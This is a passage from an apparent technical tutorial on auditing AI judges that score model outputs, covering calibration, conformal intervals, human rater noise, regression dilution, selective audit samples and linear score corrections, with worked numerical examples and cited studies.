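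The team also tested repeatability as a measure of confidence, asking each model the same question ten times and taking the share of replies that agreed with the majority. GPT-4o's calibration error rose to 47 points. The probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the two possible verdicts did little better, with an error of 45 points.

These figures may exaggerate the models' overconfidence. Six of the 14 models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers, so the scoring probably penalised something besides wrong choices. On a JudgeBench set of the same size, Norman and colleagues report accuracies of 66.7% for GPT-4o and 80.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Tian and colleagues report only 39.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's average confidence was at most about 89%, so at 66.7% accuracy it would be overconfident by at most about 22 percentage points, which is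 still a lot.

GPT-4o did far better on another task. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten models judge whether 2,700 pieces of text were faithful to their sources. With a plain rubric, GPT-4o's calibration error was 8 points. The newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had errors of 9 to 13 points.

Hsiao then added a warning to the prompt that the judge had been consistently overconfident in the past, and asked it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. The newer models' errors fell to between 3 and 11 points, and their accuracy rose slightly on average. Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The warning presumably makes models less confident in general, so it could worsen calibration on tasks where they are not already overconfident.

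Some recent models are well calibrated on average. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy at spotting AI-generated portraits. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points. But even the best July model was only about 12 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so confidence was a weak guide to which answers to trust.

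Newer models tend to be better calibrated, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which asked 15 models 200 questions, found exceptions. Its most accurate model was also not its best calibrated. The benchmark used ordinary questions, not judging tasks.

A judge that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. Afrin and Shihab used labelled examples from one task to fit an adjustment to judges' probabilities, then applied it to a different task. This did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler adjustment, fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task, did harm in 9%. Most of the judges they tested were small models.

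### Intervals built from an audit set

An auditor can use conformal prediction to work out, from a judge's past errors, how wide its intervals need to be, instead of relying on the judge's stated uncertainty. The simplest form has three steps.

1. Take an audit set of n outputs and calculate the size of the judge's error on each, ignoring the sign.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% intervals, multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and take the error at that place in the list. With 99 outputs, that is the 90th smallest.
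3. For each new output, add and subtract that error from the judge's score.

The new interval will contain the reference score with at least 90% probability. This holds for any judge, however biased, even if its errors are not normally distributed. The audited and new outputs must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee therefore does not apply if the audited outputs are easy and the new ones are hard.

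The five scored outputs from the first section had errors of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 2 points. Under the rule, an 80% interval uses the fifth smallest error, so each interval is the judge's score plus or minus 4 points, which covers most of a ten-point scale. A 90% interval would require a sixth error, but there are only five, so no finite interval has the guarantee.

Intervals can also have good coverage when the judge is poor. With a large audit set, the method would give the running example's judge 95% intervals of about plus or minus 16.7 points, only somewhat narrower than the plus or minus 19.6 needed by someone who ignored the judge and guessed 60 for every output. The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over all outputs. At a quality of 80, where this judge is much too harsh, the method's widened intervals would still contain the true value only 63% of the time.

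Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine more elaborate versions on scales from 1 to 5. These versions use the probabilities a judge gave to each possible score to predict the human rating, so the width of the interval can vary from output to output. For summaries graded by GPT-4o mini, the method the team considered the best compromise produced intervals that contained the human rating close to 90% of the time. The intervals were on average 0.7 points wide for consistency with the source text but 2.6 points wide for coherence, on a scale that spans 4 points.

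The intervals could be narrow even when the judge was poor. On fluency, they were only 0.9 points wide, although GPT-4o mini's own scores were off by almost two points on average and had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the human ratings. The method had learned from the audit set roughly where the human ratings fell, and those ratings probably did not vary much.

On reasoning tasks, which were harder, one method with the same judge reached 95% to 97% coverage, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide. Another had intervals of 1.4 to 2.5 points and covered only 69% to 79% of the ratings. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small datasets, with about 200 examples each, caused this. But the coverage guarantee holds on average for small audit sets too, so some step in applying these methods probably broke its conditions. Extending the intervals to the nearest whole ratings improved coverage.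 For example, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole rating, 3, and extending it to run from 2 to 4 adds 2 and 4.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested judges of images and text and found that some methods reached nearly 100% coverage by giving every output an interval from 1 to 5. These intervals always contain the correct score, but they give no information about the output's quality.

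*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judges. The method takes a weighted average of their endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have been reliable, and then uses a separate set of human-scored outputs to restore the guarantee. Liu argues that one judge's intervals can be misleadingly narrow because other judges would score the same text differently. But if the conditions hold, one judge's intervals already contain the human rating as often as promised, even if other judges disagree. Combining judges may still make the intervals narrower or more stable.

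### Disagreement and ignorance

A judge's verdict can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is that qualified graders often disagree, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. If 60% of experts would accept a legal summary and 40% would reject it, a judge with an accurate estimate of that split still can't predict the verdict reliably without information about which expert will grade the summary. The second is that the judge may have no information about what the experts would say, which is epistemic uncertainty. More expert labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but don't make the experts disagree less.

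The uncertainty a judge should state therefore depends on what it is predicting. Suppose its estimate of the experts' average score has an SD of 3, and individual experts differ from that average with an SD of 4. The judge should state an SD of 3 when predicting the average, but 5 when predicting the score of one randomly chosen expert, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25).

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two for verdicts that fall into categories. The judge first predicts what share of the experts would choose each category. The model then counts this prediction as a number of expert labels already collected, and that number represents the trust placed in the prediction. If the judge predicts an even split between accept and reject and the trust is 5, the prediction counts as 2.5 votes for each. If ten experts then vote 8 to 2 to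 accept, the totals become 10.5 and 4.5, and the estimated share who would accept is 10.5 ÷ 15, or 70%.

The vote totals define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about shares that add up to one. The more votes there are, the more certain the shares. A regression sets the trust for each item by learning from existing labels when the judge's predictions tend to be good, using features such as the item's similarity to those that experts have already labelled.

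The model measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the next label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. The entropy of the next expert label splits exactly into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement + ignorance

An auditor can't tell from total uncertainty alone which outputs need more labels. Two outputs can each have an estimated 50% chance that the next expert accepts them, with totals of 1 and 1 for the first and 50 and 50 for the second. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both. Ignorance makes up 0.28 bits of it for the first output but only 0.007 bits for the second, where the experts almost certainly do disagree.

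Lail tested a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 three-sided dice because the true probabilities of a die can be known exactly. The model read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would come out and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Each of the four levels of information had 125 dice. Error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the maximum.

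| Information about the die | Error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

In Lail, a judge given no information about a three-sided die predicted equal chances for all three sides and was about 91% confident. A hint that the die was weighted left its error unchanged but cut its confidence almost to zero. With strong information, it was almost exactly right but only 15% confident. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Lail reports two different errors for the directional level.

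The 91% is partly excusable, since a die is usually fair unless someone says otherwise. The low confidence in nearly perfect predictions is harder to explain. The judge may, for example, have thought the question asked whether its predicted counts would be exactly right. Lail used only one judge and one basic prompt design, so the experiment doesn't show how common this pattern is.

Lail's model did better than the stated confidence. Its estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and only 0.08 with true disagreement, while its estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error. As the model received more rolls, its estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, but its estimate of disagreement hardly changed. However, Lail gave the regression a measure of how much information the judge had about each die, and real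 audits rarely have such a clear indicator.

The judge was overconfident on real disagreement too. Lail asked the judge to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs, according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Its average error was 0.46, about three times what chance variation among the labellers would produce, yet its average confidence was 90. The regression gave the judge's predictions about the same weight on every pair, so these data barely tested whether the model can identify where a judge is unreliable, which matters for choosing which outputs to send to experts.

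### Human evaluators

People who check AI answers can also become overconfident, especially when they already know which answer the AI chose. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using two experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The questions had two possible answers and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

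In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the AI's answer every time would have achieved 75%. The average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. They moved toward the AI's answer less when it was wrong, but the average shift would still take someone from 50% to 69%, compared with 82% when the AI was right.

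Half of the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers. They deferred to the AI less and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Their probabilities were somewhat less accurate by the Brier score. Deferring to an AI that is usually right is a fairly good strategy when you can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and these participants deferred less.

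The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, stated a new probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final probability. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

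The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, still no better than accepting every AI answer. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. A separate group of ten people who did their research without AI help also scored 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, although ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

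Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including the later participants, who earned a bonus for correct answers. The published version of the study, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes some of their explanations. Many had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took that as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

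People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more, so the increase in confidence suggests that the participants gave too much weight to what they found or failed to find. Finding no contradiction can be good evidence, but only if a contradiction would have been easy to find. The result comes from only twelve questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, and online material about those may have been unusually misleading. The experiment also didn't track how confidence changed in people who researched the same answers without knowing that an AI had written them, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to trust in the AI. Recchia and colleagues note that experts might do better than the nonexperts they tested.

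## Estimating each error from audit data

The running example has so far treated the quality of every output as known. A real audit has only reference scores, and the people who give them make errors too. If h is the human score, then

h = q + u

where u is human noise, which averages zero and is unrelated to quality and to the judge's noise. Suppose that human noise has an SD of 5 and that one person scores 100 outputs. The judge is the same as before, with j = 25 + 0.5q + e, a quality SD of 10 and a judge noise SD of 5. The auditor doesn't know any of these numbers and has to work back to them from the scores, in five steps.

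1. Draw outputs at random from those the judge will grade, and have a person score them without seeing the judge's scores.
2. Average the differences between the two sets of scores to get the directional bias.
3. Find how steeply the judge's scores rise with the human scores, and correct that slope for human noise. This measures compression.
4. Calculate how much of the variance in the judge's scores is left over. This is judge noise.
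5. Compare the judge's errors with its stated uncertainty.

Blind scoring matters because people move toward an AI's answer once they have seen it, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did. A grader who did this would make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

### The average difference

The estimate of the bias is the mean of j − h over the audit set. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

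standard error = s ÷ √n

where s is the SD of the differences and n is the number of outputs.

In the example, compression contributes 25 to the variance of the differences (0.5² × 100), and judge noise and human noise contribute 25 each. The total is 75, so s is 8.66 and the standard error is 0.87 points. About 95% of such audits would put the bias within 1.7 points of its true value, −5. Human noise makes the estimate less certain but doesn't push it in either direction, and even a perfect reference would only reduce the standard error to 0.71.

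Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, recommended this calculation to doctors who wanted to replace one instrument with another. Their example compares two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the readings had a correlation of 0.94 and differed by an average of −2.1 litres per minute. The standard error of that average was 9.4, so the 95% confidence interval for the bias ran from −22.0 to 17.8. An interval this wide shows why a small average difference in a small audit is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased.

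The formula assumes that the differences are independent, which is often false when several outputs answer the same task. Lyu and Thompson therefore calculated their intervals by resampling 515 whole tasks instead of single responses. Going by the SDs and correlation they report, this made the interval for GPT-OSS's small bias about 1.5 times as wide as it would be if all 4,501 ratings were independent.

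The plain average of the human ratings is the reference to use, because rounding it can create a bias where there was none. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several judges with human raters on material that included 258 essays by language learners. Two people had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, and the researchers averaged the two ratings and rounded to a whole number. Because 46.8% of the averages ended in a half, rounding halves up raised the reference scores by 0.23 levels overall. One judge, Perplexity's Decider, looked 0.46 levels too harsh against these rounded scores and 0.23 too harsh against the plain averages. With halves rounded down, it had almost no bias (+0.004).

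### Two slopes from the same data

As with the five scored outputs, an audit set gives two different slopes. Each is the average product of the distances from the two means, divided by the variance of the score on the horizontal axis. Its standard error is

standard error = √(variance around the line ÷ (n × variance of the score on the horizontal axis))

In the example, the average product is 50, the judge's scores have a variance of 50, and the human scores have a variance of 125 (100 from quality and 25 from noise).

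| | Judge's score on human score | Human score on judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 50 ÷ 125 = 0.4 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.0 |
| Variance around the line | 30 | 75 |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.12 |

This judge halves every difference in quality, even though the slope of 1.0 in the right-hand column would suggest a perfect judge. The line in that column predicts the human score from the judge's score, which is what the regression correction needs. Compression pushes its slope above 1 and judge noise pulls it down, and in this example the two effects cancel out. To measure compression, an auditor has to start from the left-hand column. Lyu and Thompson similarly warn that in their own plots, the curves that show the judge's scores at each worker rating are not the curves that correct the judge.

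### How human noise imitates compression

The left-hand slope is 0.4, but the judge's true slope is 0.5. The difference comes from random error in the human grader's scores. An output with a human score of 80 probably scored that high partly by luck, and the average quality of such outputs is only 76. The judge's scores depend on actual quality, so they rise less steeply with the human score than with quality.

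The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from quality. Here it is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, and

apparent slope = true slope × reliability

Even a judge with no compression would have an apparent slope of 0.8 in this audit. Medical researchers have the same problem when they relate a disease to a risk factor that they can measure only roughly, and they call it regression dilution bias. Berglund (2012) explains in *Regression dilution bias* that the remedy is to divide the apparent slope by the reliability. In the example, 0.4 ÷ 0.8 gives the true slope of 0.5. The standard error is also divided by 0.8, which raises it to about 0.06, and uncertainty about the reliability adds a little more.

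In step 4, quality accounts for 0.5² × 100 = 25 of the 50 points of variance in the judge's scores. The other 25 are judge noise, so the noise has an SD of 5.

Reliability depends on the outputs as well as the grader. If the outputs had a quality SD of 5 instead of 10, the same careful person would have a reliability of 0.5 (25 ÷ 50), and the same judge would have an apparent slope of 0.25. Using a reliability figure from a different set of outputs can therefore make the corrected slope less accurate than the uncorrected one.

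Berglund also stresses that the correction is valid only if the human and judge errors are independent. People and judges may well share some errors, such as overrating long answers. If shared errors added 10 to the average product in the example, the apparent slope would be 0.48 and the corrected slope 0.6, so the judge's scores would look less compressed than they are.

Plotting the judge's error against the human score can mislead in the same way. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, show that such a plot will usually slope downward even when the true error is the same everywhere. In their example, 200 people had their blood pressure measured at the finger and at the arm. The finger reading minus the arm reading had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading, so the choice of horizontal axis reversed the apparent trend. They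 recommend plotting the difference against the average of the two readings instead, which is known as a Bland–Altman plot.

That advice suits two instruments with similar amounts of noise, but judges and people may differ a lot in how noisy their scores are. If the example's judge had a noise SD of 10, its scores would vary exactly as much as the human scores, and the recommended plot would show no trend, even though the judge would still halve every difference. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used* makes this objection for cases where one method has almost no error. In its simulated data, the true slope was 0.75, but the plot gave an estimate of 0.99.

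Sorting outputs by the judge's score instead makes the human ratings look compressed. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) had a judge and human raters score how biased chatbots' answers were, and averaged the human ratings at each judge score. The human averages were higher than the judge's scores at the low end and slightly lower at the high end, which the paper describes as a compressed range. The raters may be more moderate than the judge, but noise in the judge's scores would produce the same pattern even if both used the scale perfectly.

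### Checking for real compression

With a second human rater's scores, we can distinguish real compression from apparent compression. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays, each scored by two trained people, into bands by the first rater's score, then measured the judge's error against the second rater's score. The first rater's random errors affect the sorting but not the measurement, so they can't create a false trend.

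The running example shows what to expect. The table gives the change in the judge's error for each extra point of human score.

| | True change | One rater for both steps | A different rater for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no compression | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Judge with a slope of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Using one rater exaggerates compression and makes it appear where there is none. Using two avoids creating false compression but somewhat understates real compression, because some essays are still in the wrong band.

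Sunkavalli ran the check on four sets of essays with 11 judges. Compression persisted on two sets, where all 11 judges were harsher on better essays, with median slopes of 14% and 27% of the scoring range. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the pattern reversed, with a median slope of 8% of the range. Sunkavalli also ran the check with the first rater in the judge's place. On the two sets with compression, this produced a trend opposite to the judges', so regression to the mean can't explain the judges' results there.

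The scale may explain part of the differences in compression between kinds of essay. All 11 judges were much harsher than the raters, and a harsh judge can't take many points off an essay that is already near the bottom of the scale. That still counts as compression, but a more lenient judge might show less of it. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that a judge compresses one kind of essay because it compresses another.

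Rao and Callison-Burch instead used the disagreement between human raters as a benchmark. When they predicted one rater's scores on the learner essays from the other's, the slope was 0.50. The judges' slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, so every judge's scores changed less with the reference scores than one human rater's scores changed with the other's.

This comparison is too kind to the judges, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out. The slope between two raters is itself an estimate of one rater's reliability. The judges' slopes, however, are relative to the average of two raters, which is less noisy. If the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average of two ratings is

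2 × 0.50 ÷ (1 + 0.50) = 0.67

so a judge without compression would have had a slope of about 0.67, and dividing by that figure puts the judges' true slopes at roughly 0.44 to 0.66. Rounding added some noise to the reference scores, so the true slopes are probably somewhat higher, but they are very unlikely to be near 1.

Auditors can also avoid much of the human noise by comparing average scores between groups of outputs, provided that group membership doesn't depend on anyone's score. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) did this on a small scale. A decompiler turns a program back into source code, and a language model then tidies the result. One person and one AI judge scored 20 pairs of raw and tidied code. They mostly agreed that the tidied code was better, but the gap between the average scores was 2.8 times as large for the judge. When the person rescored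 four pairs, only 25% of the ratings were identical, so the audit can't show which individual scores were wrong. Averaging over each group cancels much of that noise, and the judge's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs.

A ratio of 2.8 could mean that the judge exaggerates differences across the whole scale, which is the opposite of compression. It could also mean that the judge just scores raw decompiler output lower than the person does, since nearly all the disagreement was about the raw code. Two groups aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

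### How bias imitates overconfidence

To check the judge's stated uncertainty, we divide each error by the SD the judge stated for that score. If the judge is unbiased and states its uncertainty accurately, the ratios have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

In the running example, the judge's stated SD is 3 for every score. Its errors relative to true quality have a mean of −5 and an SD of 7.07. The ratios of error to stated SD therefore have a mean of −1.67 and an SD of 2.36. Their root mean square (the square root of the average squared ratio) is 2.89.

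It is tempting to use only the last number, conclude that the judge's uncertainty is 2.89 times too small, and widen all its intervals by that factor. But the root mean square combines two problems:

2.89² = 1.67² + 2.36²

A third of the left-hand side comes from the bias, so widening the intervals by 2.89 treats a constant, correctable shift as uncertainty.

The widened 95% intervals would extend 17.0 points to each side of the judge's score. They would contain the true quality 95% of the time, so a coverage check would reveal no problem. But the true quality would be above the interval for 4.5% of outputs and below it for only 0.1%. If the auditor first added 5 points to every score and then widened the intervals by a factor of 2.36, they would extend only 13.9 points to each side, with the same coverage and equally many misses in both directions.

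In a real audit, human noise makes the judge look more overconfident than it is. The differences between the judge's scores and the human scores have a variance of 75, not 50, so the ratios have an SD of 2.89 instead of 2.36. (That this equals the root mean square above is a coincidence of the example.) The auditor should subtract the variance of human noise before taking the square root:

√(75 − 25) ÷ 3 = 2.36

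If the stated SDs differ between outputs, the auditor can square each ratio, subtract the variance of human noise divided by the square of that output's stated SD, and then average the results. The mean ratio doesn't need correcting for human noise. The auditor can skip the subtraction if the judge's stated uncertainty is about the score one person would give, because that uncertainty should already include human noise.

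When errors are roughly normal, the standard error of a variance is about the variance times √(2 ÷ (n − 1)). With 100 outputs, the variance of 75 has a standard error of 10.7, which gives the ratio of 2.36 a standard error of about 0.25. The audit would therefore leave little doubt that the judge is overconfident, but it wouldn't be precise enough to show whether the right factor is 2 or 2.7. In small audits the subtraction can give a negative number, which means the judge's errors are too small to detect behind the human noise.

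### Which outputs to audit

Teams that already send some outputs to human reviewers can use those reviews as audit data, but reviewers usually see outputs that somebody flagged because they looked bad, unusual or doubtful. The table shows the average difference an auditor would find in various samples, and includes a second version of the judge with a noise SD of 10. The true bias is −5 in every case.

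| Audited outputs | Judge noise 5 | Judge noise 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | −5 | −5 |
| Lowest tenth by the judge's score | −5 | −16.8 |
| Highest tenth by the judge's score | −5 | +6.8 |
| Lowest tenth by the human score | +6.8 | +6.8 |
| Highest tenth by the human score | −16.8 | −16.8 |

The running example's judge does well in the second and third rows only because the slope of human score on judge's score happens to be exactly 1. With the noisier judge, an audit of low-scoring outputs would suggest extreme harshness, and an audit of high-scoring ones would suggest generosity. This happens because of regression to the mean. Many of the lowest scores are low partly because of random error, which the human grader doesn't repeat.

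The rows for human scores combine regression to the mean with real compression. If a second person rescored the highest tenth, the average difference would be −12.8 instead of −16.8. The −12.8 difference is real, but it applies only to very good outputs.

Real audits also show bias that varies with essay quality. Sunkavalli's 12 judges were harsh on the Portuguese essays on average, but an auditor who looked only at the weakest fifth would have found them generous. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one judge, Jev, had a bias of −1.02 levels on the weakest learner essays and −1.63 on the strongest.

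Testing on selected outputs can also make a useless fix look successful. Suppose a team collects the outputs on which the judge and a person disagreed most, rewrites the judge's prompt and scores them again. The disagreement will probably shrink even if the new prompt is no better, because the original disagreements were partly due to chance. *The need to control for regression to the mean* describes the same effect in medicine, where people seek treatment when their symptoms are worst and then improve whether or not the treatment works. To avoid this, the team can test the new prompt on a fresh random sample or also rescore the same outputs with the old prompt.

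A team can still audit more flagged outputs than others if it knows each output's chance of selection. It then gives each output a weight of 1 divided by that chance. Take the judge with a noise SD of 10, and suppose the team flags the lowest-scoring tenth of a large batch and audits 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs. The average differences are −16.8 and −3.7. A plain average of all 100 differences gives −10.2, which is twice the true bias. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the batch gives

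0.1 × (−16.8) + 0.9 × (−3.7) = −5.0

The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 for a random sample of 100, because only 50 outputs represent nine tenths of the batch. The same weights also correct the slope of the judge's score on the human score.

Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. If the team audits only flagged outputs, the data contain no information about the other nine tenths. Likewise, a team that reviews only the verdicts its judge said it was unsure of can't learn whether the others are as accurate as the judge's stated confidence implies.

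### What a second human rating buys

Correcting for human noise requires an estimate of its variance, which can't be obtained from a single rating per output. If a second person scores some of the audited outputs, the variance of human noise is half the variance of the differences between the two ratings. In the example, those differences have a variance of 50, so the noise variance is 25. Subtracting it from the human scores' variance of 125 leaves a variance of 100 for quality, so the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8.

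The second human score for an output should come from a different person. Someone who scores the same output twice may repeat the same personal preferences, just as an AI judge repeats its stable biases toward particular outputs, and this would make the scores look more reliable than they are. Two people with the same training may also share errors, which would have the same effect.

Rating outputs a second time improves the estimate of bias only slightly. If the auditor in the example collected another 100 ratings, rating new outputs would reduce the standard error of the bias from 0.87 to 0.61, while rating the same outputs again would reduce it only to 0.79. It therefore makes sense to rate many outputs once and some of them twice.

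Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give a formula for how many second ratings are enough. Let λ be the correction factor, 1 divided by the reliability. The standard error of its estimate from m outputs with two ratings is about

standard error = (λ² − 1) ÷ √m

For a reliability of 0.8, λ is 1.25, and 78 second ratings are enough to estimate λ to within 10% with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 15% takes 35. For noisier graders with a reliability of 0.5, as in the learner essays, the researchers' table gives 864 second ratings for 10% precision and 216 for 20%.

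With too few second ratings, the correction can make the estimate worse. In a medical example from Berglund, the uncorrected slope was −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to −0.39. Correcting it with second measurements on only 2% of the participants gave a slope of −0.57, with a much wider interval from −0.78 to −0.36. Berglund also notes that the correction is unnecessary for testing only whether the slope differs from zero, since noise shrinks a nonzero slope but doesn't make it zero.

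The rule against extremes doesn't apply to choosing outputs for a second rating. According to Berglund, rescoring only the 20% to 30% of cases with the most extreme first ratings often gives almost as much precision as rescoring all of them. This works because selecting on the first rating doesn't change the slope of the second rating on the first. The auditor needs to estimate reliability from that slope, or with another method that allows for the selection, because the usual formula based on variances would overstate it.

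With three or more human ratings per output, an auditor can also compare the judge's agreement with people to the raters' agreement with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does this by holding out one rater at a time and measuring that rater's agreement with the median of the other raters' scores. When GPT-4-turbo judged summaries of computer code, it agreed with people significantly less than this baseline on every criterion. The same was true for summaries on which the raters largely agreed, so disagreement among them can't fully explain the result.

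### What an audit without a reference can't show

An auditor cannot detect bias or compression from the judge's scores alone, without human scores or other outputs of known quality. The judge in the running example produces scores with a mean of 55 and a variance of 50. A judge with the same noise but no bias or compression would produce the same distribution if the outputs had a mean quality of 55 and an SD of 5. Repeating the judgments shows how much the scores vary from run to run, but that variation could also be the same for both judges.

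Adding more judges helps only partly. Comparing their scores shows how their severity differs, and later sections explain how educational testing does this with raters who score overlapping sets of work. The comparison can also expose some overconfidence. If two judges each state an SD of 3 but the differences between their scores have an SD above 6, at least one of them is overconfident, no matter how their errors are related.

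Agreement among judges is much weaker evidence, because judges can share errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human scores on all seven datasets that used graded scales. On the learner essays, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers also compared Jev's most confident errors on these datasets with the answers of three other models. In 96% of these comparisons, the other model gave the same wrong answer, when about 50% would be expected if errors were independent.

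## Can one linear correction repair both errors?

A judge that scores too low and uses too little of the scale seems easy to repair with one linear correction. The argument for this has three premises.

1. Adding a constant to every score removes the directional bias.
2. Multiplying every score by a constant restores the spread.
3. A straight line, c + d·j, both adds and multiplies.
4. So one line, fitted to an audit set, repairs both errors.

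A linear correction consists of a multiplier and an added constant. The constant removes the bias, at least on average, but "spread" can mean several things, and each requires a different multiplier.

In the running example, the judge's score is j = 25 + 0.5q + e, where quality q has a mean of 60 and an SD of 10, and the noise e has an SD of 5. The judge's mean score is 55, so adding a constant 5 points to every score removes the average bias and lowers the typical error from 8.7 points to 7.1. After this correction, however, outputs with a quality of 80 score 10 points too low on average, and those with a quality of 40 score 10 points too high. The constant also works only for outputs similar in quality to the audited ones, because a compressed judge's bias changes with the quality of the outputs it grades.

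### Three lines that remove the same bias

There are three natural ways to choose the multiplier. The regression correction predicts quality with the least squared error. The spread-matching correction gives the scores the same mean and SD as quality. The inversion correction solves the judge's response line, j = 25 + 0.5q, for q. All three turn the judge's mean score of 55 into 60, so they remove the bias.

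| | Regression | Spread matching | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | j + 5 | 1.41j − 17.8 | 2j − 50 |
| Typical error | 7.07 | 7.65 | 10 |
| SD of corrected scores | 7.07 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Share of outputs above 75 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 14.4% |

If quality and noise are normally distributed, 6.7% of the outputs have a true quality above 75. Spread matching places the same share above 75, regression places a quarter as many there, and inversion places more than twice as many.

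Let k be the SD of quality divided by the SD of the judge's scores, which is 1.41 in the example, and let r be their correlation, 0.71. The regression slope is r × k, the spread-matching slope is k, and the inversion slope is k ÷ r. If the correlation were perfect, the three lines would be identical and the argument for a single line would hold. The inversion slope is 1.23 times the regression slope at a correlation of 0.9, and four times the regression slope at 0.5, which is about the correlation Sunkavalli's judges reached on the Portuguese essays.

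Inversion has the largest error because it magnifies the noise. Solving the response line turns each score into q + 2e, so noise with an SD of 5 becomes an error with an SD of 10. Ignoring the judge and answering 60 for every output would be equally accurate. Inversion does have one advantage, which appears when we group outputs by quality or by corrected score.

| | Regression | Spread matching | Inversion |
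|---|---|---|---|
| Average corrected score when quality is 80 | 70 | 74.1 | 80 |
| Average quality when the corrected score is 80 | 80 | 74.1 | 70 |

A student whose essay deserves an 80 would prefer inversion, because the other two lines give such essays less than 80 on average. An employer who sees a corrected score of 80 and wants to know what score the essay deserves needs the regression line. No line can meet both needs unless the judge's scores have no noise. Spread matching produces an average error of the same size in both cases.

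A correction can place the right share of outputs above 75 and still pick the wrong ones. Only 43% of the outputs that spread matching places above 75 belong there, compared with 63% for regression and 30% for inversion. But regression finds only 16% of the outputs that belong above 75, while inversion finds 66%. None of the lines changes the judge's ranking; they only change where the cutoff falls in it.

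Real audits fit these lines to noisy human scores. The noise doesn't change the regression line on average, so an auditor can fit that line directly, but it does change the other two. With the human noise from the previous section, the human scores have an SD of 11.2, so matching their spread requires a multiplier of 1.58 and puts 9.0% of outputs above 75. Inverting the apparent slope of 0.4 gives a multiplier of 2.5 and puts 19.8% of outputs above 75. An auditor who wants to recover the spread of quality itself, or the judge's true response to quality, first has to correct for the reliability of the human scores.

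### Why a compressed judge may need only a shift

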